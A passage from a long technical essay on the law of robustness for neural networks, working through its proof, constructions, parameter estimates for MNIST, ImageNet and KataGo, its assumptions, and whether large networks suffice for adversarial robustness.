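up to constants. With 10,000 points, 100 dimensions and L = 3, the typical correlation is about 0.003, so a correlation of 0.5 would be more than 150 times the usual size. The union bound over roughly eᵖ functions then gives L ≥ ε√(nd/p). A rough argument also accounts for the sharper factor ε/σ. The noise is typically of size σ, which may be much smaller than 2, and smaller noise makes a correlation of ε even less likely.

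The same reasoning shows how much of the bound comes from smoothness. If f can be arbitrarily steep, as long as its values stay between −1 and 1, its fluctuations can be of size 1, and the chance of correlating with the noise is about exp(−nε²). The union bound then requires only about nε² parameters. Wu and colleagues made this observation, and Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives a full proof. Fitting the data to well below the noise level therefore requires roughly n parameters, and requiring the fit to be smooth adds the extra factor of d.

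The constants that this outline ignores are large. Peter proves the original law with every constant written out, and the floor becomes

(ε/512) · √(nd/(cQ)), where Q = p · log(48WJ/ε) + log(16/δ)

W is the size of the region that the parameters may occupy, J is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the parameters, and δ is the permitted chance that the result fails. The proof also requires nε² to be at least 4,096 × log(16/δ). The 10,000 examples in the table are too few to meet this condition for any δ. Even if they were enough, the floor on the Lipschitz constant for 10,000 parameters would be below 0.01 instead of 10. That would be useless, because any function that equals +1 at one point on a sphere of radius 1 and −1 at another has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, since the points are at most 2 apart.

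Peter did not try to make the constants small, and a better proof might improve them considerably. For now, the theorem establishes how the lower bound changes with n, d and p, but calculating a specific value from √(nd/p) also requires assuming that the true constant is close to 1.

### A sum of bumps comes close to the floor

A lower bound can be correct and still be far too low. Bubeck and Sellke checked theirs by constructing functions that nearly reach it.

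Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always at least 1 apart, unless there are exponentially many of them. This leaves room to put a cone at each data point, pointing up if the label is +1 and down if it is −1. Each cone has height 1 at its data point and falls to zero at a distance of ½. The cones don't overlap, so their sum has exactly the right value at every data point and is never steeper than a single cone, which has a slope of 2.

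The d coordinates and the label of each of the n data points specify this function, so it takes n(d + 1) numbers. About nd parameters, the number the law requires, are therefore enough for a smooth fit. For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, the function takes 1,010,000 numbers.

The construction can also use fewer parameters if it projects every point onto a fixed set of m dimensions, with m smaller than d, and builds the bumps there. It then needs only about nm parameters. The projection multiplies the distances between points by about √(m/d), so the bumps must be narrower, which makes them steeper by a factor of √(d/m). Since m = p/n, this factor equals √(nd/p), the same expression as in the law.

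For example, keeping 10 of the 100 dimensions cuts the list to about 100,000 numbers. Distances shrink to about a third, so the bumps become about 3.2 times as steep, which matches the second row of the table. The method breaks down when p nears n, because the few dimensions left can't keep the points apart. No proof can improve the law for data like these by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

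An actual neural network can do the same thing at the large end of the range. In the 2020 paper, Bubeck and colleagues wrote down a two-layer network with one neuron per data point:

f(x) = Σ 10yᵢ · ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The product xᵢ·x is 1 when x is the data point xᵢ and is below 0.9 at all the other data points, so each neuron is active at only one data point. There it contributes 10 × 0.1 × yᵢ, which equals the label. The network's Lipschitz constant on the sphere is 10, however many dimensions there are. For sizes in between, their networks were steeper than the conjecture allows. The Lipschitz constant grew in proportion to n/k instead of √(n/k), ignoring a logarithmic factor, so a network with a tenth as many neurons could be ten times as steep, compared with about three times under the conjecture.

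These constructions prove what is possible but would make poor classifiers, because nearly every new input falls outside all of the bumps, where the function is zero. They also illustrate why the law holds for the steepest slope but not the average one. The bumps take up a tiny fraction of the space and the function is flat everywhere else, so its average slope is close to zero.

### Distilling and pruning

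If a smooth fit requires a large network, a developer might train a large network and then shrink it. In distillation, for instance, the developer trains a small network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a large one (the teacher). Suppose the teacher has a million parameters and fits the 10,000 noisy examples with a Lipschitz constant near 1, and the student has 10,000 parameters.

A smooth teacher does not lower the bound on the student's Lipschitz constant. The theorem covers every setting of the student's parameters at once, however they were chosen, including settings that ordinary training would never find. If the student matches the teacher closely enough to fit the noisy labels, its Lipschitz constant is still at least about 10.

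Losing part of the fit may be harmless. A student that learned the pattern g from its teacher but none of the noise would have a training error of about σ², and the law would give no lower bound on its Lipschitz constant. Such a student can be both small and smooth if g is smooth and a small network can represent it. But the bound doesn't apply because the student hasn't fitted the noise, and a small network could also have learned g without the noise if it had been trained without a teacher.

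In pruning, the developer trains a large network and then deletes most of its weights, often the smallest ones. The developer uses the data to decide which weights to keep, so that choice can itself store information about the labels, which a count of the surviving weights misses. Kumar and colleagues proved that the law still holds if p is replaced by an effective parameter count, which is the number of surviving weights plus the information that the pattern of deletions carries about the data, up to logarithmic factors.

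That second part can be larger than the first. The choice of which 50,000 weights to keep out of a million can carry up to about 286,000 bits. A pruned network with 50,000 weights might therefore be smoother than an ordinary network of that size, for which the floor in the running example would be about 4.5. It could not go below the floor for the network it came from, because the effective count never exceeds the original number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors. If the developer deletes weights before training and without looking at the data, the pattern carries no information about the data, and the result is equivalent to an ordinary network of the smaller size.

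### What depth changes

The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, √(nd/p), does not include the number of layers. A wide, shallow network and a narrow, deep one with the same number of parameters have nearly the same lower bound, because the union bound in the proof depends only on how many distinguishable functions a network can produce.

Depth affects that number through the quantity J in Peter's formula. In a deep network, a small change to an early weight passes through all the later layers, and each of them may magnify it. If every layer can magnify a change by a factor of B, D layers can magnify it by about B^D. The parameters then need a much finer grid, and the logarithm in Q grows roughly in proportion to D. This lowers the provable floor by a factor of up to about √D, or about 10 for a network with 100 layers. The lower floor reflects a limit of the proof technique and doesn't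 establish that deep networks are smoother than shallow ones of the same size.

Depth matters more if the weights can be arbitrarily large. Without a limit on their size, no finite grid covers all the settings, so the count of roughly eᵖ functions fails. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unlimited weights that break the law. Two-layer networks can't break it this way, at least for the most common choices of ψ. Shmalo proved the 2020 conjecture, up to a logarithm, for weights of any size whenever ψ is made of straight-line pieces, as ReLU is. In such a network, each neuron puts a crease in the function, and creases in different places cannot cancel each other. A very large weight therefore either makes the function very steep or creates a crease that another neuron removes exactly. In the second case, a network with modest weights could have computed the same function.

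## How many parameters the law predicts for digits, photographs and Go

The law of robustness predicts how many parameters a network needs to reach a chosen level of smoothness. A Lipschitz constant of about 1 takes about nd parameters, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke calculated this for two collections of images, and Branwen applied their result to Go. The hard parts are choosing d and accounting for a constant that the calculation omits.

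### Handwritten digits

MNIST contains 60,000 small grey pictures of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. The pixels don't vary independently, since neighbouring ones tend to match and the corners are nearly always blank. Bubeck and Sellke therefore used an effective dimension, the number of directions in which the pictures really vary. They tried values from 15 to 150, which give between 900,000 and 9 million parameters.

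They compared this with an experiment in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which trained networks of several sizes on digits altered by a strong attack. The smallest networks got about 10% of attacked digits right, the same as a network that always gives one answer. Accuracy on attacked digits jumped to roughly 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% by 3 million.

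Bubeck and Sellke thought the law's prediction was far from perfect but much better than the older rule of one parameter per training example. Neither is clearly closer to the size at which the jump came, which was about three times what the old rule predicts and less than a quarter of the law's lowest figure. Only the slow climb to 3 million parameters favours the law.

The law also doesn't predict the jump, because its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant falls gradually as the network grows. In the experiments, small networks learned nothing useful when trained against the strong attack, so the jump may simply mark the size at which this kind of training starts to work.

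### Photographs

Bubeck and Sellke estimated that each of ImageNet's 14 million photographs has about 200,000 values but an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude lower, or about 2,000. Multiplying 14 million by 2,000 gives 28 billion, and they stated the result as a range of 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained to resist attacks on ImageNet had between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, so the shortfall could be anywhere from tenfold to a thousandfold. Their figure of about a hundredfold is the middle of that range.

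Even the number of photographs to use in the estimate is open to question. Most research on robust ImageNet classifiers uses a standard subset of about 1.3 million, for which the same calculation gives fewer than 3 billion parameters.

The dimension matters more, and the figure of 2,000 is a guess. A measurement that Bubeck and Sellke also cite is far lower. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated dimension from the distances between similar pictures. Doubling the distance from a point takes in about four times as many neighbours if the points lie on a flat sheet, eight times as many if they fill a solid block, and 2ᵈ times as many in d dimensions, so the researchers could estimate d from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Their estimates ran from 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours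 they used, and from 7 to 13 for MNIST. To check the method, they applied it to pictures of dogs from an image generator in which only ten input numbers could vary, and the estimates settled near 10.

| Dimension of ImageNet | Basis | Parameters (14 million × dimension) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Measurement by Pope and colleagues | 560 million |
| 2,000 | Guess by Bubeck and Sellke | 28 billion |
| 200,000 | Every raw value | 2.8 trillion |

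If the right dimension is 40, robust ImageNet networks had already reached the required size by 2021, so the law does not explain why they performed so poorly.

The two methods agree on digits, so digits can't be used to choose between them for photographs, where they differ by a factor of 50. Dividing the 784 values of an MNIST picture by a hundred, as Bubeck and Sellke did for ImageNet, gives about 8, which is within the measured range of 7 to 13.

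A dimension above 40 may be justified, because isoperimetry depends on how widely the data spread as well as on how many directions they vary in. If pictures of one kind fill a sphere of radius r instead of radius 1, a function with slope L varies across them only as much as a function with slope rL varies across the full-sized sphere. In the isoperimetry formula, this has the same effect as raising the dimension from d to d/r². Bubeck and Sellke mention this effect but give no value of r for ImageNet. To raise the dimension from 40 to 2,000, r would have to be about 0.14.

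The raw count of input values is the hardest of the three to defend. Pope and colleagues resized generated pictures to between 16 and 256 pixels a side. Networks needed about the same number of examples to learn from the largest pictures as from the smallest, even though the largest had 256 times as many values. A parameter estimate based on the raw count would be 256 times as high for the largest pictures as for the smallest.

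### Noise, test accuracy and distance

Setting p equal to nd also assumes that the labels are as random as coin flips. The theorem multiplies the lower bound by ε/σ, which reduces the parameter requirement to ε²/σ² times nd. This factor is at most σ², because the error of a fit can't be negative.

For digits, σ² must be small, since people rarely disagree about which digit a picture shows. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating σ² as the error rate of good ordinary classifiers, which is a couple of per cent for digits. If σ² is 0.02, the requirement for MNIST falls fifty-fold, to between 18,000 and 180,000 parameters, entirely below the size at which robust accuracy jumped. The best ordinary ImageNet classifier that Pope and colleagues list was 88.55% accurate, which would make σ² about 0.11 and cut the requirement from 28 billion parameters to about 3 billion.

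The theorem requires at least some noise in the labels. If the labels were perfectly predictable, a small network might fit them smoothly and exactly. Bubeck and Sellke believe some version of the law may hold even then, but proving it would mean studying how networks learn, not only which functions they can represent.

The experiment also did not measure the quantities in the law. The law relates error on the training pictures to the network's steepest slope, called its Lipschitz constant, while the experimenters recorded robust accuracy on new pictures. Bubeck and Sellke assumed that good robust accuracy implies a low training error and a small Lipschitz constant. But a network can be steep in places that no permitted attack reaches, and robust accuracy can fall on training pictures while it rises on new ones. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019)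 reported this for most of the MNIST variants it tested, as networks were given more digits to train on.

The law also measures a change by its straight-line length, whereas the experimenters limited the change to each pixel. If every pixel of a digit changes by one brightness level, the total length is 28 levels, the same as when a single pixel changes by 28 levels. A limit of one level per pixel allows only the first change. Bubeck and Sellke expect a version of the law to hold for such limits, but they did not prove one.

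### The missing constant

All the figures so far assume that the constant in front of nd is about 1. The proved constant is far smaller, because Peter's version of the law includes a factor of ε/512. This factor is squared to get a parameter count, which makes the constant at most 1/262,144, since ε can't exceed 1.

For ImageNet with 2,000 dimensions, the requirement then drops from 28 billion to about 107,000. That figure is a bound on Q, which is roughly the parameter count times a logarithm of at least 3.9. The theorem's guaranteed minimum is therefore at most about 28,000 parameters, far fewer than any robust ImageNet network has.

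The way the required number of parameters grows with the data is still a reason to take the law seriously for large datasets, but we can't use it to determine whether ImageNet needs a billion parameters or a hundred billion.

In low dimensions, the theorem doesn't establish that a smooth fit requires a larger Q than a non-smooth one. Peter proves that fitting noisy labels, smoothly or not, requires Q to be at least about nε²/1,024. If the Lipschitz and isoperimetry constants are both 1, the bound for a smooth fit is nε²d/262,144, which is d/256 times as large. That is about eight times the general bound with 2,000 dimensions. With 40 dimensions, the smooth-fit bound is the lower of the two, so it adds nothing.

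The theorem does not apply to digits with a noise level of 0.02, because it requires nε² to be more than 11,000 and here nε² is 60,000 × 0.02² = 24.

The MNIST experiment could be used to estimate the missing constant. Robust accuracy rose between 200,000 and 3 million parameters, while nd was somewhere between 900,000 and 9 million, so the constant could be anything from about 0.02 to about 3. Multiplying the 28 billion for ImageNet by these values gives a range from about 600 million to more than 90 billion parameters. Robust networks had, again, already reached the lower end.

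### A thousand times too small for Go

Branwen estimated that existing Go and chess networks have about 0.1 billion parameters. He assumed that Go is about as hard as ImageNet, and took the top of the ImageNet range, 100 billion parameters, as the size that robustness requires. On those figures, KataGo is a thousand times too small. It would be a hundred times too small if robustness required only the bottom of the range, and less than six times too small if it required the 560 million parameters predicted for 40 dimensions.

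His figure for KataGo's size is roughly right. KataGo's training site gives no parameter counts, but *KW-20250917-002* (2025), a hobbyist's page about a modified KataGo network, lists a file of about 331 megabytes. At four bytes per parameter, that is about 83 million parameters. The network has 28 blocks of layers and computes 512 values, called channels, at each point of the board. KataGo introduced this size only in May 2024, after Branwen wrote. A network from December 2023 that FAR.AI's adversaries beat has 18 blocks and 384 channels. The parameter count grows roughly with the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels, so the older network probably has about 30 million. These are the right counts to use because the law counts the shared weights of convolutional layers only once.

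The formula can also be applied to Go directly, without assuming that Go is as difficult as ImageNet. KataGo learns from self-play positions to predict good moves and the eventual winner. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced KataGo, reports about 241 million training samples from 4.2 million games. The file name of the December 2023 network, which *Positional adversarial training* quotes in full, gives a count of 3.9 billion rows of data. By November 2026, volunteers had contributed 5.4 billion rows from 106 million games to KataGo's public training run.

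A Go board has 361 points, so representing each point with one number gives a dimension of 361. The effective dimension is presumably lower. The table also uses 40, but that value comes from photographs, so the results are only an illustration.

| Training examples | Number | Parameters if d = 40 | Parameters if d = 361 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, 2019 run | 241 million | 10 billion | 87 billion |
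| Positions, December 2023 network | 3.9 billion | 160 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Positions, public run by November 2026 | 5.4 billion | 220 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| Games, public run by November 2026 | 106 million | 4 billion | 38 billion |

If the table is taken literally, the December 2023 network is between 5,000 and 50,000 times too small, a larger shortfall than Branwen's. But the law assumes independent examples, whereas positions from the same game share a winner and often differ by only a few stones. Counting each game as one example, as in the last row, cuts the required number of parameters about fifty-fold.

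The required number of parameters also rises whenever KataGo plays more games against itself, even though the difficulty of Go stays the same. It is 22 times higher for the public run than for the 2019 run.

The law may not apply to KataGo, because it covers only networks that fit their training data to below the noise level. Go data are very noisy, since the winner from an even position depends on moves not yet played. The December 2023 network had more than a hundred positions for every parameter. Its file name records 8.5 billion training samples, so it trained on each of the 3.9 billion rows about twice on average. It therefore had little opportunity to memorise who won each game. If KataGo learned only the predictable part of its data, the law sets no minimum on its size.

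### Small changes and distant positions

The law is about how sharply a network's output changes. Someone who attacks a photograph looks for a sharp change, so that two nearly identical pictures get different answers. An adversary in Go doesn't need a sharp change, so even a correct parameter count for Go would concern a different kind of failure from the one the adversary exploits.

In one game described in *Positional adversarial training*, the adversary established a group in the centre by about move 65, and KataGo had loosely surrounded it by move 98. The adversary then surrounded those KataGo stones and captured them on move 217. In another game, which the adversary won with a different exploit, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24 because the adversary had played so many moves that strong players avoid. The adversary reached these positions through long sequences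 of legal moves, not by slightly altering an ordinary position.

A perfectly smooth network could lose the same way. KataGo's evaluation of the ring hardly changes while the adversary surrounds it, and by the time it does change, the ring is lost. The network reacts too little to important stones, unlike a classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon because it overreacts to irrelevant changes in the image.

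Correct play in Go may require a steep function. Suppose each point of the board is 1 for a black stone, −1 for a white stone and 0 if empty, all divided by 19 so that a full board has length 1. Adding one stone then changes the input by 1/19. A single stone can decide whether a large group lives, and therefore who wins, so a correct evaluation sometimes has to move from −1 to +1 over that distance. Its Lipschitz constant must then be at least 38. With L = 38, the law's requirement of nd/L² parameters becomes 361n/1,444, or n/4, which no longer includes the extra factor of d that the law adds for smooth functions.

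*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) points out that robustness has an obvious definition for images, where an attacker can change the input only within a fixed budget, but not for Go. The paper proposes three definitions, none of which uses a distance between inputs. A program may be robust if it never makes a losing blunder that a human would avoid, if an adversary needs a great deal of computation to learn to beat it, or if it can overcome its weaknesses efficiently by computing more before each move.

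Network size could still matter in Go for a reason unrelated to smoothness. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page warns that a network with only six blocks has too few layers to process the whole board at once. Such a network may be unusually weak with very large groups and capturing races, which Go networks already handle badly. Adding layers would help, but adding the same number of parameters to the existing layers might not. A wide, shallow network could therefore have all the parameters the law requires and still be unable to trace a ring of stones around the board.

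## Which assumptions the law needs

The parameter counts for photographs and Go are only as reliable as the assumptions behind the law of robustness. Mathematicians have since relaxed most of these assumptions without weakening the law much. The two that matter far more than the rest are that the data has isoperimetry and that the model fits its labels with error below the noise level.

### Weights of limited size

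The law counts parameters, so it fails if a single parameter can hold unlimited information. For example, a model's only parameter could be a position in a numbered list of smooth functions. If the list is long enough to include a good fit for any possible labels, the model can fit any dataset smoothly.

Bubeck and Sellke turned this idea into a three-layer network. They divided a sphere in d dimensions into 2ᵈ cells by the signs of the coordinates. With at most 2ᵈ/100 random data points, most points are alone in their cells, so a function with the right value in each cell fits them. The network contains one such function for every way of labelling the cells, and its one adjustable parameter selects which to use. In 40 dimensions, it can fit at least three quarters of 11 billion points with a Lipschitz constant of about 25,000, whereas √(nd/p) with p = 1 is about 660,000.

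But the selecting number may have to be about 330 billion digits long. The function ψ inside the neurons is so contrived that Bubeck and Sellke do not know how to write it explicitly. They left open whether ReLU networks can do the same.

No network on a real computer has such parameters. A weight stored in 32 bits can take at most about 4.3 billion values, so p weights allow at most about e^(22p) different networks. The union bound then holds with 22p in place of p, however large the weights are. This change reduces the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant by a factor of less than 5.

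Shmalo's proof for two-layer networks needs no limit on the weights because it counts the kinks in the function instead of the parameters. Each ReLU neuron creates a kink along a flat boundary. Shmalo merges any neurons that share a boundary into one, then picks a point on each boundary that lies on no other boundary. Near that point, the other neurons together contribute a constant slope, so any change of slope across the boundary comes from that boundary's neuron alone. The slopes of a function with Lipschitz constant L lie between −L and L, so the change is at most 2L.

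About kd numbers of limited size are therefore enough to describe a smooth function with k kinks, since they give the direction, position and strength of each kink. The union bound can then be taken over functions instead of weights. Up to a logarithmic factor, this gives a lower bound of order ε√(n/(k + 1)) whenever k is at most n. A network with a million neurons but only 1,000 distinct kinks has the same lower bound as a network with 1,000 neurons.

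This argument fails if ψ is smooth. Two neurons with nearly the same boundary and huge opposite weights can then add up to a function that changes slowly, and it has no kink whose size would limit the weights.

Shmalo also trained two-layer networks on 192 random points in 24 dimensions, with a penalty that favoured smooth fits. Going from 24 neurons to 384 lowered the measured Lipschitz constant only from 5.5 to 4.8, while √(n/k) fell from 2.8 to 0.7. The constant fell much less than the law allows, though the training may have missed smoother fits.

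### Data without isoperimetry

The factor d in the law comes from isoperimetry. Suppose inputs have 100 coordinates but only the first one varies, anywhere between −1 and 1. The function that returns this coordinate has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its value still varies widely across inputs, and the other 99 coordinates don't reduce that variation.

Wu and colleagues assumed only that the inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin. A function with Lipschitz constant L can then vary by up to 2L across the data, whereas isoperimetry limits its typical variation to about L/√d. The rest of the proof is similar and gives a lower bound of order ε√(n/p) on L. Under this bound, a Lipschitz constant near 1 requires about n parameters instead of nd.

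That is hardly more than fitting the data requires. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network needs at least nε² parameters to fit its labels by a margin of ε below the noise. With p = nε², the new lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, and with more parameters it is lower. But fitting both +1 and −1 labels takes a Lipschitz constant of at least 1 anyway. The bound could exceed 1 only for networks too small to fit the data.

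Wu and colleagues concluded, more hopefully, that about n parameters may be enough for a robust fit. They pointed to networks with about a million parameters that robustly fit the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10. But a weaker lower bound doesn't show that smaller networks suffice, and the original law also predicts 20 parameters per picture if the effective dimension is 20. They also wrote that their bound confirms the two-layer conjecture for weights of limited size. However, the conjecture is about the number of neurons, and a network with k neurons has about kd parameters, so their bound is too low by a factor of √d.

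Wu and colleagues proved a second lower bound on a function's steepness, of order ε × n^(1/d). It does not depend on p, so adding parameters cannot remove it. When n points lie in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, some neighbours are only about n^(−1/d) apart. If noise gives close neighbours different labels, a function that fits them has to be steep.

This lower bound matters only when the number of examples is exponential in the dimension. n^(1/d) reaches 10 with 1,000 examples in three dimensions, 10 billion in ten and 10⁴⁰ in forty. For ImageNet's 14 million photographs, it is about 1.5 with 40 dimensions and 1.01 with 2,000. The proof also divides these values by at least 768, so the bound rules out nothing for photographs. It does show that even an infinitely large network can't fit noisy data smoothly if the data are dense enough.

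Many distributions lie between full isoperimetry and none. Peter considered data on which large deviations of a smooth function are exponentially rare, a weaker requirement than the Gaussian-like rarity in the original law. Under a similar condition, Bubeck and Sellke expected only a lower bound of order n√d/p. Peter proved the original bound of √(nd/p), provided that the parameter count times a logarithm is at most about 61n.

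A smooth fit is supposed to take about nd parameters, which exceeds that cap when the dimension is large. For high-dimensional data, the theorem can therefore show that networks with about n parameters must be steep, but not that a smooth fit needs nd parameters. Peter also proved that the theorem needs some cap, using an artificial example whose dimension grows exponentially with the number of data points.

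### Mixtures, dependent samples and several outputs

Real datasets contain several kinds of input, so Bubeck and Sellke treated the data as a mixture, with dog photographs as one component and ships as another, for example. Their floor depends on the largest isoperimetry constant c of any component. Peter replaced this with the weighted average of the constants. If 99% of inputs come from a component with c = 1 and the rest from one with c = 100, the average is 1.99, and the floor is about seven times as high as it would be using c = 100.

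With 14 million photographs, a margin ε of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, Peter's condition allows only four components. ImageNet has far more kinds of object than that, so the theorem covers it only if four well-behaved components can describe them all, or if someone improves the constants.

Peter also proved the law for inputs that form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each input depends on the past only through the one before it. The lower bound stays the same, but the theorem requires that the influence of earlier inputs fade quickly enough and that Q be less than n/2,700. It therefore doesn't apply to networks with anywhere near nd parameters.

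The law also requires the labels to be independent of each other once all the inputs are known. Neither Go data nor text meets this condition. All the positions in one game of Go have the same label, the game's winner. In text, the word a language model must predict becomes part of its next input, so anyone who knows all the inputs knows nearly all the labels.

The original law covers functions with one output, but a classifier with K classes has K outputs. Peter's lower bound still holds unchanged if steepness is measured as the square root of the sum of the outputs' squared Lipschitz constants. For the ordinary Lipschitz constant of the whole output, the proved bound is lower by a factor of √K, or about 32 for 1,000 classes. This reduction disappears if the noise is independent of the input. In other cases, nobody knows whether the reduction is real or comes from the method of proof.

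According to Peter, an earlier law by Das, Batra and Srivastava (2025) loses a full factor of K and requires an amount of data that grows as K³. But that law covers a wide family of error measures called Bregman divergences, including squared error and relative entropy. Relative entropy is closely related to the loss that developers usually minimise when they train classifiers and language models. Bubeck and Sellke also showed that for any bounded loss that changes gradually with the prediction, a smooth model with too few parameters can't have a much lower loss on its training data than on new data.

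The law also holds for sparse networks, where most weights are zero. Bubeck and Sellke showed that when training chooses which s of the p weights are non-zero, s replaces p in the lower bound, apart from an extra logarithm that accounts for the choice. Kumar, Luo and Sellke's effective parameter count is more precise because it includes only the information about the data that the choice actually carries.

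### Fitting below the noise

All of these versions concern models that have fitted some of the noise in their labels. Suppose one label in ten is wrong at random, and labels are +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The best possible model outputs 0.8 when the true answer is yes and −0.8 when it is no, and its average squared error is 0.36. Training can reduce the error on the training data far below 0.36 only if the model learns which examples have wrong labels. The model then has to change its answer abruptly around each of those examples, which is why a smooth fit needs many parameters.

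Training error usually falls gradually, so a developer can avoid fitting the noise by stopping training when the error reaches the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke suggested this early stopping as a way to avoid the law's size requirement, which doesn't apply to a model whose training stops in time. They cited experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) as evidence that it works in practice. But the model may still be steep for other reasons, and the developer has to estimate the noise level.

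Training about once on each example has a similar effect. The model's average error on examples it hasn't trained on yet can't be below the noise level. Training on an example may store something about its label, which can bring the error on old examples below the noise level. But a single small update usually stores much less than hundreds of repetitions do.

An argument in Wu and colleagues' proof also provides a practical test. No model's average error on new data can be below σ², so if its training error is σ² − ε, the gap between the two errors is at least ε. A developer can measure this gap without knowing σ², and it is an upper limit on how far the model has fitted the noise. With a noise level of 0.5 and a gap of 0.01, the law's requirement falls from nd parameters to at most nd/5,000.

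### Self-play programs and language models

KataGo's December 2023 network had about 130 training positions for every parameter, which limits how much noise it could memorise. A margin of ε takes at least nε² parameters, where n is the number of training examples, so with p parameters ε can be at most about √(p/n), or 0.09 for this network. If n counts games instead of positions, it is much smaller, and the limit on ε rises to about 0.6.

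If ε = √(p/n), the law's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, ε√(nd/p), equals √d whatever the values of p and n. For a Go board this is 19, whereas correct play needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 38. So even if KataGo memorised as much as its size allows, the law would not imply that it is steeper than correct play requires. This conclusion comes from a counting argument that ignores constants. Comparing KataGo's errors on old and new games would give better evidence of how much it memorised.

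For large language models, the answer depends on the stage of training. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of which it sees only once or a few times. The labels are very noisy, since most passages could continue in many ways. By the same rule, a model with 10 billion parameters that trains on a trillion words could fit them by a margin of at most about 0.1. It will still memorise some passages, partly because text on the web repeats itself. But the law concerns the average error over the training data, which a few memorised passages barely change.

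Developers later train the model on much smaller collections, such as 100,000 answers with human ratings. The model could easily memorise these ratings, including the noise. But a model with 10 billion parameters has 100,000 parameters for each rated answer, which meets the law's requirement unless the effective dimension of the answers is above 100,000. Nobody has shown that text has isoperimetry, so the requirement may not apply. If these rough counts are right, the exploits that people find in large language models are not caused by the shortage of parameters that the law describes.

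## Whether enough parameters are enough

Branwen predicted that much larger networks "will be sufficient" for robustness, but the law implies only that small networks can't fit noisy data smoothly. For size to be sufficient, a large network must be able to represent a robust fit, training must find that fit, and the fit must resist attacks on inputs outside the training set.

### Whether a robust fit exists

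For random high-dimensional data, about nd parameters are enough to represent a smooth fit, because a sum of bumps can do it with that many. But robustness may not require smoothness everywhere. A network could give the right answer throughout a small ball around each training point and change arbitrarily steeply elsewhere.

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, calculated how much capacity robust fitting takes. They measured capacity by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. If a family can fit any n well-separated points in d dimensions, with any labels, and keep each label constant throughout a ball around its point, its VC dimension must be at least of order nd. Fitting the points alone requires a VC dimension of only about n, up to a logarithmic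 factor. Bubeck and Sellke regard this result as a restricted version of their law.

*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) derives the factor d from pairs of balls. However d fixed points, one on each coordinate axis, are labeled +1 or −1, two balls that nearly touch can be positioned so that one contains all the +1 points and the other all the −1 points. A family that can separate every such pair of balls can therefore label the d points in every possible way. With n/2 pairs, this gives nd/2 points.

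A VC dimension of nd requires roughly nd parameters if the number of layers is fixed. But VC dimension also grows with depth, and a deep network with P parameters can have a VC dimension of about P². The requirement then falls to about √(nd) parameters. For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, that is 1,000 parameters instead of a million.

The size of the balls matters too. Kim and colleagues define the robustness ratio ρ as the radius of the protected balls divided by half the smallest distance between two training points with different labels. At ρ = 1, the closest balls would touch. Ignoring constants, logarithms and an extra d parameters for reading the input, their results for ReLU networks are:

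| Robustness ratio ρ | Enough parameters | Necessary parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5n√d) | √n | √n |
| From there to 1/(5√d) | n · d^(1/4) · √ρ | √n |
| Above 1/(5√d) | n · d² · ρ⁴ | ρ² · d · min(n, d) + √n · min(1/√(1 − ρ²), √d) |

In the middle row, the network may be wrong on an arbitrarily small share of each ball. A randomly changed input would almost never land there, but an attacker might find one that does.

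Kim and colleagues build these networks by first projecting the data onto fewer dimensions. For small balls, they then divide the remaining space into numbered cells and have the network memorise the label for each number. The projection brings the points closer together but leaves the balls the same size, so larger balls soon overlap. The network must then keep more dimensions, about ρ²d, which is why the parameter count rises so quickly with ρ.

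For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, about 100 parameters are necessary and sufficient when ρ is below two millionths. At ρ = 0.4, the number needed is somewhere between about 1,800 and 2.6 million, a range that includes the law's figure of a million. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) had already proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that about nd parameters are enough for any ρ below ½. They counted only non-zero weights, whereas Kim and colleagues also count zeros.

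A network with 100 parameters does not contradict the law, because it is smooth only inside tiny balls and can jump between +1 and −1 just outside them. It also needs very precise weights. Ten thousand coin-flip labels contain 10,000 bits of information, so each of the 100 parameters must store about 100 bits. Kim and colleagues show that their networks of this kind use close to the minimum possible precision. At 32 bits per weight, any network would need at least 313 parameters to store those labels. The law's limits on the weights rule out storing 100 bits in each one.

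The figure of nd is therefore the number of parameters needed for smoothness everywhere. Resisting small perturbations of the training points may take far fewer, so nd parameters may not be necessary for the kind of robustness that experimenters measure.

### Whether training finds it

Ordinary training can fail to find a robust network even when a small one exists. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves this for data in well-separated clusters, each with a single label. These labels contain almost no noise, so the law sets no minimum size. The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks and idealised training with infinitely small steps. Once the training error is low enough, the network moves towards a solution that labels new inputs well but can be fooled by a small change to them. This happens at every width, so adding neurons doesn't help.

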